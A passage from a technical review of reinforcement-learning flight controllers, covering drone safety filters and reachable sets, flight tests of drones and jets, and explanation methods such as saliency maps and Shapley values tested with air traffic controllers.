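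Zongo and Wei name one advantage of the action filter, which is that it can provide a proof that the drones stay in the safe set, whatever the policy does. The observation filter has no guarantee of its own because it only changes what the policy receives, and a policy that responds badly to a dangerous situation will also respond badly to a simulated one. The corrected observations may even contain combinations of positions and speeds that never occurred in training. An attacker who could also falsify headings could make a head-on encounter look like a crossing, and the filter would not correct this because it assumes that headings are accurate.

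The action filter that Zongo and Wei tested does not have the guarantee either. As with TRUST-UP, the guarantee requires at least one permissible action in every safe state. Zongo and Wei do not prove that there is one, and when no action qualifies, their filter applies the least bad one. The filter also predicts the next second by assuming that the intruder holds its speed, although the intruder's policy may be speeding it up. Choosing the observation filter in this study therefore gave up only the possibility of a guarantee, since the action filter they tested did not have one.

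The two studies' methods could be combined by training the policy on false observations and using the filter to correct its input in flight. Zongo and Wei have not tested this, but they expect the two defences to complement each other because training shapes how the policy responds to danger, while the filter ensures that the danger appears in its input.

The invariance penalty and the observation filter could also work against each other. The penalty trains the policy to make the same decision on the true observation as on the most alarming one, while the filter gives the policy an alarming observation to change its decision. The two alarming observations differ because one comes from a learned value function and the other from a formula for distance and closing speed. But the more closely they agree, the more the robust policy will have learned to ignore the filter's warnings. Training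 on observations that hide danger, which the attacker in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' study can produce, might avoid this conflict, because the policy would then learn to discount reassuring observations instead of alarming ones.

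## Learned controllers in real flight

Zongo and Wei's filter assumes a fixed limit on how wrong the positions can be, and it works poorly if this limit is too low or too high. Filters that protect a drone against turbulence face the same problem. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) let the drone estimate the disturbance and adjust the limit during flight. They tested this on a real Crazyflie in a "canyon" between two walls that gradually close in. Most of the turbulence comes from the drone's own propellers, as the air they push bounces back from the walls and the ground.

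### Every state the drone could reach

Before the drone carries out an action, the filter computes the drone's *forward reachable set*, every state it could reach within the next few time steps under any disturbance inside the limit. If the set touches a wall, the action might cause a collision.

The filter stores the set as a *zonotope*, a shape with a centre c and a list of *generators*, which are the columns of a matrix G:

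$$\mathcal{Z} = \{\, c + G\xi \;:\; -1 \le \xi_i \le 1 \,\}$$

Each generator is a direction in which the state may shift, and ξᵢ sets how far it shifts, forwards or backwards.

In an invented example, a drone drifts towards a wall at 0.1 m/s, and the policy proposes to do nothing about it. The filter looks ahead in steps of half a second. In each step, turbulence can change the drone's speed by up to 0.1 m/s in either direction:

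$$p_{t+1} = p_t + 0.5\,v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le 0.1$$

Here p is the distance the drone has moved towards the wall, v is its speed and w is the disturbance.

| Time | Centre (p, v) | Generators | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | (0.05, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) | 0.05 m |
| 1.0 s | (0.10, 0.1) | (0.05, 0.1), (0, 0.1) | 0.05 to 0.15 m |
| 1.5 s | (0.15, 0.1) | (0.10, 0.1), (0.05, 0.1), (0, 0.1) | 0 to 0.30 m |

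If the drone would touch the wall at 0.25 m, the filter rejects the action. If turbulence could change the speed by only 0.04 m/s per step, the positions after 1.5 seconds would range from 0.09 to 0.21 m, and the filter would accept the action.

Each step only requires moving the centre and the existing generators according to the equations and adding a generator for the latest disturbance. This is fast enough to do in flight, even though the Crazyflie's state has six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. The equations must be linear, but a quadrotor's are only approximately linear, and only at small tilt angles. Hadjiloizou and colleagues tighten the limits on the drone's state and commands to allow for this approximation.

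### Accept or replace

The controller repeats this loop 50 times a second:

1. The policy proposes a thrust and two tilt angles.
2. A prediction model estimates the range of disturbances for the next few steps.
3. The filter computes the forward reachable set and checks that it contains no obstacle. It also checks that the drone could get back to its current state from anywhere in the set.
4. If the action passes both checks, the drone carries it out and the policy learns from it. Otherwise, a conventional controller chooses the action, and the policy skips that training step.
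5. The program compares the drone's actual movement with the movement its model predicts in still air, and logs the difference as the disturbance.

The check for a route back to a safe state is meant to keep the drone safe beyond the few steps the filter looks ahead. The drone starts in a safe state, and every accepted action leaves it such a route.

This argument has two gaps. The backup controller's actions bypass the checks, and its design assumes still air. Hadjiloizou and colleagues allow a backup that is provably safe or one that only works well in practice, and they used the second kind in their flights.

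The other gap is in the check itself, which uses a *backward reachable set*. By definition, this set contains the states from which the drone can return to its current state under any disturbance within the limit. But turbulence can always push the drone slightly off at the last moment, so no drone can be sure of returning to one exact state, and a strict check would reject every action. The published formula is more lenient, since it includes a state if *some* disturbance within the limit would let the drone return. A wider limit then enlarges the set when it should shrink it. A proper check would have to test whether the drone can return to a small region around the current state that is large enough to absorb the disturbance.

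### Learning the limit

The disturbance in the log is

$$w_t = x_{t+1} - f(x_t, u_t, 0),$$

where x is the state, u the action and f the model of the drone in still air. It therefore includes errors in the model as well as turbulence. A linear regression, updated during the flight, uses the recent states, actions and disturbances to predict the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the disturbances to come. The filter then assumes that each disturbance will lie between μ − 3σ and μ + 3σ.

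This range is a statistical estimate, so the guarantee is statistical too. Even if the disturbances follow a normal distribution and the prediction is exactly right, one value in 370 falls outside the range. At 50 steps a second, each component of the disturbance does so about once every seven seconds. A single value outside the range will rarely cause a collision, but the reachable set no longer covers everything that can happen. For other distributions, up to 11% of the values can fall outside.

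The assumption is weakest while the model is still learning. Hadjiloizou and colleagues describe no initial phase in which the drone keeps the worst-case limit until the predictions prove accurate. In their tests, the drone takes at least 100 seconds to approach the canyon, which gives the model plenty of data before the drone enters. But that data comes from calmer air, so the resulting limit may be too narrow for the air in the canyon. In the example above, the drone might narrow its limit from 0.1 to 0.04 m/s and allow the drift towards the wall. If the turbulence then returns to its earlier strength, the drone can hit the wall.

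Hadjiloizou and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover a sudden push from a person. They expect it to handle gusts if the model predicts more than a mean and a standard deviation, but they have not tested this. A cautious engineer could start with the worst-case limit, narrow it gradually, and return to the worst-case limit as soon as a measurement falls outside the predicted range.

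### Fewer interventions between the walls

The drone flew the course five times with the learned limit and five times with a fixed worst-case limit. It moved very slowly. Inside the canyon, its goal advanced in 5 cm steps at least ten seconds apart.

In the canyon, the filter accepted 25% of the policy's actions with the fixed limit and 63% with the learned limit. The learned limit more than doubled the policy's opportunities to learn, which was the aim of the study, but the backup controller still made more than a third of the decisions.

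These percentages measure how permissive the filter was, not how safe the drone was, since a filter that accepted everything would have scored 100%. Hadjiloizou and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer, but they do not report how close the drone came to the walls or how often the disturbance left the predicted range.

The policy also had an unusually simple task. It was trained only to match the actions of the conventional backup controller, so a perfectly trained policy would fly exactly like that controller. More training steps bring it closer to that controller, which probably makes its actions more acceptable. Part of the rise from 25% to 63% may therefore come from the extra training rather than the narrower limit. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's exact position throughout, and a separate computer did the calculations.

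### Finding obstacles with a camera

*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests a much faster drone that has to find the obstacles itself. Its depth camera measures the distance to each point in the picture. The policy receives a 100 × 60 depth image, the drone's speed, attitude and previous action, and the position of the goal. It outputs a thrust and three attitude angles 100 times a second, and a standard autopilot carries out these commands.

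Zhang, Lei and colleagues trained their policy with PPO on 1,000 simulated drones at once. Rewarding a drone for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal can trap it in a dead end, so they measured progress along the shortest route around the obstacles. They also penalized approaching an obstacle too fast. Both reward terms require a complete map, but only during training. In flight, a barrier-function filter corrects the policy's commands.

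They tested the effect of each part in 400 simulated flights per speed. These are the shares of flights that reached the goal without a collision:

| Version | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line reward | 51.75% | 35% | 21.25% | 0% |
| Shortest-route reward | 62.25% | 67.75% | 56.25% | 43.75% |
| With penalty for fast approach | 84.5% | 94% | 52.25% | 37.25% |
| With penalty and filter | 88.75% | 100% | 75% | 47.5% |

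The penalty helped a great deal at low speeds but not at all at high speeds, where the filter helped more. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so it is nine times as long at 9 m/s as at 3 m/s, and small errors by the policy matter more at high speed. The filter intervened in 13% of time steps in complex simulated scenes.

### Provably safe around what the camera sees

The filter converts the policy's command into an acceleration and, if necessary, replaces it with the nearest one that meets the barrier condition. Zhang, Lei and colleagues call the permitted accelerations a "provably safe set", but the proof applies only to the closest obstacle point in the current depth image.

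The filter cannot account for obstacles outside the camera's view or thin branches that the camera fails to detect. The closest point can also jump from one obstacle to another between two images, which the barrier condition does not allow for. The images are also always slightly old when the drone acts on them. At 7 m/s, a drone acting on a 50 ms old image has moved 35 cm since the image was taken.

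Like TRUST-UP, the filter sets no limit on acceleration, so it can command more than the motors can deliver. The published condition also has a reversed sign. As written, it would steer the drone towards the obstacle, though the test results suggest the reversed sign is only a misprint.

The filter took 0.09 ms on average and at most 0.39 ms of the 10 ms available for each step. These times do not include capturing the image or running the network, and Zhang, Lei and colleagues give no figure for the whole chain from camera to motors.

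### Simulated and real results

In another simulated test, the complete system flew through 16 new scenes. The real flights took place on a 15 m indoor course with four layouts of increasing difficulty, each flown ten times at each speed.

| Target speed | Success in 160 simulated flights | Failures in 40 real flights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 96.9% | None reported |
| 5 m/s | 96.3% | 1 |
| 7 m/s | 73.8% | 3 |
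| 9 m/s | 56.9% | Not flown |

In simulation, the strongest competing method was another learned policy, which succeeded in 51% to 71% of flights. A conventional planner succeeded in 71% of flights at 3 m/s but less than 1% at 5 m/s.

At 7 m/s, the drone had a higher success rate in reality (92.5%) than in simulation (73.8%), but the simulated course was 64 m long and the real one 15 m. If failures are equally likely on every metre, a success rate of 73.8% over 64 m corresponds to about 93% over 15 m. The close match with the real rate is partly luck, because the obstacles also differed, but it suggests that the longer course could explain the lower rate in simulation.

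Four failures in 120 flights of 15 m amount to one failure per 450 m flown. A delivery drone would normally fly above such obstacles, but it would also fly many kilometres a day. Zhang, Lei and colleagues did not report any real flights with the filter switched off, so we cannot tell from the real flights how much the filter contributed.

Outdoors, the drone flew more than 35 m through a forest at an average of 7 m/s, using a policy retrained with fewer obstacles and a higher speed limit.

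They also tested the drone with moving obstacles, which were not part of its training. In simulation, it succeeded in 64 of 100 flights among many moving obstacles, and most failures involved an obstacle approaching from outside the camera's view. In real flights, it avoided a single obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s, slower than walking pace, in all ten attempts. With only ten flights, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

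### A business jet that learned in the air

The best-documented flights of a full-size aircraft used a Cessna Citation II, a business jet that Delft University of Technology operates jointly with the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller that starts each trial with no knowledge of the aircraft. It spends the first 20 to 25 seconds measuring how the aircraft responds to preset control movements, and from this learns to follow commands for how fast to pitch or roll. The controller is much simpler than a deep neural network because it represents the value function with a quadratic formula, which a flight computer can update quickly.

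*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) lists 36 trials between November 2022 and December 2023. Seven failed, five of them among the first ten trials. In two of these five, the controller got the effect of the elevator backwards and moved the elevator the wrong way, and the aircraft left its normal flight condition (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024, *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*).

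In most of the early trials, the controller's estimates were fixed after a learning phase, so it could not correct such a mistake. Later versions kept learning throughout, and two of the remaining 26 trials failed. Those were the only two in which the crew extended the flaps to 40 degrees and then retracted them while the controller was flying. Though few, these failures matter because an adaptive controller is supposed to handle large changes in how the aircraft responds.

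Protection came from people and from the aircraft's certified fly-by-wire system, which carried out the learned controller's commands. No filter of the kinds described above checked those commands. One laptop let the crew switch the controller off, and another showed how well the controller's predictions matched the measured motion. The pilots set the speed and height, balanced the aircraft and operated the flaps and landing gear. A program, rather than the pilots, gave the learned controller its commands to follow, and the controller handled only pitch or only roll at any one time.

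### Fighter jets with a safety pilot

The US Air Force has tested machine-learning agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16. Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights in December 2022 against simulated opponents. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes 21 test flights that led to mock dogfights with a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 m) of each other. Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent but never had to during the dogfights. Neither account says whether the agents were trained with reinforcement learning.

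Helsing (2025) reports that its agent, which trained by playing against itself in simulation, controlled a Saab Gripen E, a Swedish fighter, on two days over the Baltic Sea. The agent manoeuvred against another Gripen beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. The company's press release includes no failure rates or flight data.

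These flights show that a trained policy can control a large, fast aircraft through real sensors and actuators. They provide much less evidence about passenger or delivery flights, because a trained pilot was ready to take over. A delivery drone has nobody on board, and an air taxi may have a pilot, but that pilot would have less time to react because the aircraft flies lower. The Citation trials took place at heights of at least 2,000 m, from which even a free fall takes about 20 seconds, compared with about eight seconds from 300 m. The Delft thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* describes the method's practical use in civil aviation as non-existent because of safety concerns.

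### What the simulators missed

DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency, reports no major problems in the first X-62A flights but some differences from the simulated results. The Citation trials show how such a difference can become dangerous. The team had no accurate models of the aircraft's sensors, so it was difficult to test in simulation how the controller would respond to sensor noise and delays. The delays range from less than 1 ms for control-surface positions to about 300 ms for airspeed. Konatala and colleagues suspect that noise contributed to the wrong estimates of the elevator's effect.

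Zhang, Lei and colleagues prepare their policy for the gap between simulation and real flight by adding noise, delays and missing data to the simulation. They also leave motor control to the autopilot, so the policy depends less on details that a simulator gets wrong. This preparation works only if the real errors resemble the simulated ones. Hadjiloizou and colleagues measure the gap in flight, since their disturbance is the difference between the model's prediction and what happened. The Citation controller trains without a simulator, but it can then learn something false while it is flying the aircraft.

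### From the test course to the city

None of the civil tests comes close to a normal working day over a city:

| Condition | Canyon drone | Camera drone | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and gusts | Only the drone's own airflow | One documented forest flight, wind not reported | Not tested |
| Rain | Indoors | Not reported | Not reported |
| Motor or engine failure | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
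| Other traffic | None | One slow obstacle | None |
| Amount of flying | 10 slow flights | 120 indoor flights of 15 m, plus a few others | 36 short trials |

A drone passing the corner of a building can go from sheltered air into a strong crosswind within a second. This is the worst case for a limit learned from recent flight data, because the filter has just narrowed the limit in response to the calm air. The drone could widen the limit before it reaches a corner, but someone would have to map the corners first. Rain could be a particular problem for the camera drone, because drops on the lens might hide an obstacle or look like one.

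A failed motor undermines both drones' filters, because they rely on a model of how the drone responds to commands, and that model assumes four working motors. The canyon drone would treat the lost thrust as a large disturbance and probably hand over to its backup controller, which also assumes four motors. The Citation controller is meant for such emergencies, but Konatala and colleagues say they have not yet tested it against requirements for engine failure, turbulence, and how well the aircraft would handle for a pilot.

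For both drones' filters, a state is safe if it is clear of obstacles. Over a busy street, a drone also needs somewhere to come down away from people if it can no longer stay in the air, and neither filter accounts for this.

An operator would need about 30,000 flights without a failure, all using the same controller, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one flight in 10,000 ends in a failure. A controller that keeps learning does not meet this condition because it changes between flights. Resetting it before every flight, as the Citation team did between trials, avoids this problem, but the controller then starts each flight having learned nothing about the aircraft.

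## Explaining conflict-resolution agents to controllers and engineers

Flight tests show how often a learned policy fails, but not why it acts as it does. Researchers have developed several kinds of post hoc explanation for engineers and air traffic controllers, and tests with working controllers have had mixed results.

### Climbing through layers of traffic

Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues mapped a policy's actions to find out what it had learned (*Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). They simulated a city in BlueSky with 16 layers of drone traffic, each 7.62 m (25 feet) thick. All drones in a layer fly in roughly the same direction, so they seldom meet. A drone that descends to deliver a package, or climbs to return to its warehouse, loses this protection because it must cross layers where traffic flies in other directions.

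About 5% of the drones are changing height at any time, and only these manoeuvre to avoid other aircraft. The rest hold their course at 10 m/s. The paper's two figures for traffic density contradict each other, but they would match if their units were swapped, giving about 55 drones per square kilometre.

The required separation is 50 m horizontally and 7.62 m vertically. Groot and colleagues use "conflict" to mean a *predicted* loss of separation, which the drone may still be able to prevent. The policy receives data on up to five intruders, including the time until each one's closest approach, the horizontal distance at that moment, and a flag that shows whether the intruder is in conflict with the drone. It chooses a new action every 1.5 seconds.

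They trained the policy with *soft actor-critic*, an algorithm that learns from stored experience and also rewards some randomness in the actions, so that the policy keeps exploring. The reward is +1 for reaching the target layer and −1 for a loss of separation. There were four versions of the policy, which could change:

- vertical speed only
- vertical and horizontal speed
- horizontal speed and heading
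- all three

### Making a heat map of actions

To make the heat map, Groot and colleagues recorded the policy's actions in simulation, along with the time and distance of closest approach for the first intruder on its list. The time and distance are the map's axes, and the colour at each point shows the average action. For turns and changes in horizontal speed, they averaged only the size of the change, because left and right turns would otherwise cancel out.

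Each point on the ACAS Xu maps shows a single decision, but each point on Groot and colleagues' maps is an average over everything not plotted, including the other four intruders. If, at some point on the map, the policy climbs at 5 m/s in half the cases and at 1 m/s in the other half, the map shows 3 m/s, a speed the policy never chose there. A second map showing how much the actions vary at each point would reveal this. The maps of turns also cannot show which way the drone turned.

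### Acting before a conflict

The map for the policy that controls only vertical speed has a sharp line at 50 m. The policy climbs or descends at one speed if an intruder will pass within 50 m horizontally and at another if it won't. Changing vertical speed does not affect that distance, so there is little reason to react any earlier.

The other three maps have no such line. The policies they show manoeuvred even when the intruder was going to pass more than 50 m away, although the reward gave them no direct incentive to. Groot and colleagues interpret this as preventive behaviour that leaves the drone more room if another aircraft appears.

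Preventive action could reduce the *domino effect*, in which avoiding one aircraft creates a conflict with another. Every method in the study led to more predicted conflicts than taking no avoiding action, but two of the learned policies led to fewer than MVP did. One controlled horizontal and vertical speed, and the other controlled horizontal speed and heading. MVP is a rule-based method that treats each intruder as a source of a repelling force and reacts only once a conflict is predicted.

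The policy that controlled horizontal speed and heading also had fewer losses of separation than MVP with the same controls, even though it resolved a smaller share of predicted conflicts. With the policy, 0.33% of predicted conflicts became losses of separation, compared with 0.15% with MVP, so the policy must have had less than half as many predicted conflicts.

The paper's abstract says that the preventive behaviour can be "directly linked" to the decrease in conflicts, but the evidence is circumstantial. The policy with all three controls also acted early, yet it had one of the largest increases in predicted conflicts. Groot and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would be to block the policy's manoeuvres whenever no conflict is predicted and count the conflicts again.

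The maps also helped to find a fault in two of the policies, the one with only vertical speed and the one with all three controls. Both changed height slowly when there was no danger. This reduces losses of separation per minute but not per manoeuvre, because the drone spends longer crossing traffic. Groot and colleagues suggest raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to give later penalties more weight.

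### Turning a map into a rule

Groot and colleagues propose using such findings to improve readable methods like MVP. An invented example of a new rule is "if an intruder will pass between 50 and 100 m away within 20 seconds, turn 5 degrees to widen the gap". An engineer could read this rule, test it and predict what it will do.

It is unclear whether such a rule would work as well as the policy. The simplest version would have MVP react at 100 m instead of 50 m, but Groot and colleagues point out that larger margins are thought to cause more manoeuvres and therefore more conflicts. The learned policies may have avoided this through the size and timing of their manoeuvres, which an averaged map blurs. The rule would also have to work when every drone follows it. In the simulation, the other drones never reacted to a preventive turn, but in real traffic one drone's turn could trigger another's.

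### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* shows how sensitive a network's output is to each input. Mehmeti and colleagues compute it from the highest action value:

$$\text{saliency}_i = \frac{\partial Q_{\max}}{\partial s_i}$$

Here sᵢ is one of the inputs, and a large positive or negative result means that a small change in that input would change the value a lot.

In Mehmeti and colleagues' study, an aircraft crosses a square of 40 by 40 nautical miles (74 by 74 km) with a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step it can turn 5 degrees left or right or hold its heading. The six inputs are the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance to the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. Bar charts show each input's saliency during one flight of about 315 steps. The zone's coordinates have the highest saliency as the aircraft passes the zone, and the distance to the target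 has the highest towards the end. Mehmeti and colleagues conclude that the policy's focus shifts from safety to the goal. No users took part in the study.

This conclusion is doubtful because the no-fly zone is always in the same place. Suppose one network computes a value as 100 plus a term for the aircraft's position, and another computes it as 5z plus the same term, where z is a coordinate of the zone. Since z is always 20, the two networks always give the same value. But the saliency of z is 0 in the first and 5 in the second. A high saliency for the zone's coordinates therefore does not show that the policy has learned to respond to the zone's location.

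Saliency can also miss an important input. Suppose the value drops sharply when an intruder comes within 100 m but does not change between 60 m and 50 m. The saliency of the distance at 60 m is then close to zero, even though the intruder is the reason the value is low. The gradient describes only the effect of a small change, and moving the intruder by a metre would make no difference.

### Shapley values

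*Shapley values* measure how the network's output changes when whole inputs are missing. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the network's output.

Suppose a policy slows a drone down with probability 0.9. Input A is the distance to an intruder and input B is its closing speed. Without either, the probability of slowing down would be 0.2. With A alone it would be 0.5, and with B alone 0.3. How much credit A gets depends on whether it is added before or after B, so the Shapley value averages over both orders:

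| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| **Average** | **0.45** | **0.25** |

The two values add up to 0.7, the whole difference between 0.2 and 0.9. For a set F of n inputs, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr],$$

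where v(C) is the output when only the inputs in C are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in C come before input i.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, show that this is the only way to divide the credit that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole difference.
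- Inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares.
- An input that never contributes gets nothing.
- If the aircraft chooses between two policies at random, each input's share is the weighted average of its shares under the two policies.

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute, because the number of subsets doubles with each additional input. Groot and colleagues' policy with all three controls has 54 inputs, which form about 18 quadrillion subsets. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network to estimate the values for any state. This network can keep learning as the policy changes, but its estimates contain errors. For air traffic, engineers can also treat all the data about one aircraft as a single input, so that the ownship and five intruders form only 64 subsets. The values then show which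 aircraft mattered, which is probably what a controller wants to know first.

### What it means to remove an input

A neural network needs a number for every input, so a program that removes an input must replace its value with another number. Zero is a poor choice, since a distance of zero would mean a collision. Beechey and colleagues also point out that a policy that never saw a placeholder in training has not learned to treat it as missing data.

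The usual solution is to average the output over many possible values of the missing input. The *marginal* method takes these values from all recorded states, regardless of the known inputs. In flight data, this can create impossible states, such as Groot and colleagues' conflict flag being on for an intruder that will pass 200 m away. The policy never trained on such states, so its outputs for them mean little.

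The *conditional* method uses only values that fit the known inputs, which avoids impossible states. However, it can give credit to an input that the policy ignores. Suppose that a policy slows down with probability 0.9 if the conflict flag is on and 0.1 if it is off, and ignores the distance of closest approach. The flag is on half the time, and the distance always reveals whether it is on. If the flag is now on, the two methods divide the credit as follows:

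| Method | Credit for flag | Credit for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.4 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both results are correct, but they are useful for different questions. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the distance input fails needs the marginal result, which shows that this policy would act the same way. The conditional result shows which information about the situation would let someone predict the action. Readers who don't know which method produced an explanation can easily misread it.

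### Explaining an action, a value or an outcome

Beechey and colleagues distinguish between explaining what a policy does, what it predicts and what results from its action. They use the example of a self-driving car at a junction. This can be adapted to an aircraft flying straight towards a round no-fly zone with its target directly behind the zone, so that going left or right takes equally long.

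| What to explain | Quantity to divide among the inputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Probability of choosing the action | A heading slightly to the left makes the aircraft pass on the left |
| Value | The predicted return | A shorter distance to the target raises the prediction |
| Outcome | The expected return if the policy had to make this decision without some of its inputs | The heading makes no difference because both routes are equally long |

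An explanation of an agent's value estimates can mislead someone who wants to understand why it chose an action. Mehmeti and colleagues' saliency maps have this problem, because an input that raises the values of all three turns equally gets high saliency without affecting which turn the aircraft makes. SafeDQN-X's separate safety and goal values also describe predictions, although they let people compare actions. An accident investigator would be most interested in the outcome, such as whether the aircraft would still have lost separation if the policy had not relied on a faulty position.

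### Testing three explanations on 26 people

Hamm tested explanations on people, in a thesis at TU Wien. The policies controlled aircraft in BlueSky-Gym, a set of reinforcement learning tasks based on BlueSky. Hamm used three methods:

- maps based on Shapley values, which show which aircraft influenced a decision most
- heat maps of actions, which show where the policy's decision changes
- a policy made of several specialised parts, with readable rules that show whether it is currently following its route or avoiding traffic

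The third method resembles the visible switch between policy and filter in TRUST-UP. Its design explains only which part is in control, and each part can still be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

Among 26 participants from industry and research, understanding improved by 19% to 61%, depending on the task, but trust rose by only 0.22 on a five-point scale. The improved understanding is the more valuable result, since more trust is useful only if the policy is trustworthy.

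### Why experienced controllers preferred the bare solution

Two larger European projects tested explanations on air traffic controllers, and in both, more explanation did not make the advice more acceptable. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, recruited 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to finish their training. The participants watched a conflict develop for 45 seconds and then received a solution from a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly varies and combines candidate solutions. There were three displays:

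- **Black box:** only the proposed paths and instructions
- **Heat map:** the same solution, with areas marked safe or dangerous based on the alternatives the algorithm had tried
- **Storyboard:** a sequence of pictures that included alternatives and the last moment to act

All 11 experts preferred the black box, saying it was easier to understand and let them decide faster. Six students preferred the black box, three the heat map and one the storyboard. Students trusted the advice more than experts did, but trust did not differ significantly between the displays. Some participants worried the heat map would hide important information on the radar screen. Many thought the detailed explanations would be more useful in training or planning, when there is more time.

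The experts tended to compare the algorithm's solution with their own. One was reluctant to accept somebody else's solution because he might not be able to recover quickly if something went wrong. The black box probably also benefited from familiarity, because it looked most like the tools the controllers already used.

In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 working controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. Each controller received 18 pieces of advice. Some matched the controller's own style, some matched the group's, and some came from a reinforcement learning program that adjusted the settings of MVP. The advice appeared as a heading line alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, or with both the diagram and a written explanation.

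The level of explanation had no significant overall effect on acceptance, agreement, workload or response time, and responses tended to be less favourable with more explanation. Westin and colleagues sensibly suggest that this was because the written explanation included the distance at which the two aircraft would pass, so controllers could see whether it matched their own preference. In one scenario, half the controllers normally left a distance close to the one the program advised. With the full explanation, these controllers changed the advised distance by a median of zero, while the other half changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles (4.8 km).

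An explanation can therefore succeed by leading someone to reject the advice. Westin and colleagues conclude that the aim should be an informed decision, not acceptance. But their experiment included no advice known to be wrong, so it cannot show whether explanations help controllers catch errors.

Smaller studies also suggest that controllers care more about the solution than about how it is presented. *Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* reports no significant difference in acceptance or workload between a display that stated the variables behind the advice and one that let the 16 participants infer them. In *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, nine trainees accepted advice more often when it matched their own way of solving conflicts. However, controllers in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting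 Automation Acceptance* still rejected 25% of their own earlier solutions when these were disguised as automated advice.

### Better results with drone operators

Experiments on supervising drones and other uncrewed vehicles have produced more encouraging results. In a typical task, a program recommends one of two vehicles for a mission, and the operator decides whether the recommendation is right. A more transparent program also shows its reasons and the expected result. According to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, several studies found that transparency helped people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes similar findings, with no increase in decision time or perceived workload.

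The difference from air traffic control may come from what the studies measured. The vehicle tasks have a right answer, so researchers can count correct decisions. A conflict between two airliners usually has several safe solutions, and an experienced controller may prefer one the program did not choose. The participants also differ. Those in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, for example, were 73 undergraduates, who would not have had an experienced operator's habits. Choosing a vehicle is also a different job from keeping drones apart in flight.

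The best evidence on handling errors in air traffic control comes from a study of a display that shows the traffic without explaining the algorithm. *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display* (Trapsilawati, Chen et al., 2021) found that an automated aid improved conflict resolution by 13.7% and reduced workload by 46.4% compared with working without it. The study also tested a display that shows aircraft and their altitudes from the side. When the aid first failed, the awareness controllers gained from this display made up for 30% of the drop in performance. Controllers who can check the traffic themselves can notice bad advice without knowing how the algorithm works.

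*Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, concludes that controllers work safely with tools that are not completely reliable because they know when a tool is likely to be wrong and how to work around it. For a learned policy, a warning such as "unreliable when three or more aircraft are close" might therefore be more useful than a detailed account of each decision. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) still lists as future work the question of how transparency can help controllers understand automated agents.

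### Convincing but wrong

People who find an explanation clear and convincing may still be misled by it. If a saliency map highlights the no-fly zone whenever the aircraft is near it, most people will believe that the policy is watching the zone, because that is what a careful pilot would do. Asking users whether they are satisfied cannot reveal that the map is wrong. Engineers have to test the explanation against the policy itself, which they can do in several ways:

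- **Change the inputs.** If an explanation names an input as important, changing it should affect the decision more than changing an input it calls unimportant. Mehmeti and colleagues could move the no-fly zone and see whether the aircraft flies a different route. The changed situation must be physically possible.
- **Scramble the network.** If an engineer replaces the network's weights with random numbers and the explanation stays much the same, it does not depend on what the policy learned.
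- **Use a policy with a known answer.** A policy that responds only to the conflict flag can show whether a method gives credit to inputs that the policy ignores.

Counterfactual explanations are the easiest to check. If the explanation is that the drone would have held its speed with the intruder 60 m further away, an engineer can move the intruder that far and rerun the policy.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), on testing AI agents in a simulation of UK airspace, requires agents to explain their plans accurately to human assessors. Experienced controllers can judge whether a plan is sensible. Assessors can also check whether the stated plan is the agent's real one by comparing it with the log of what the agent did next.

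### Policies that people can read

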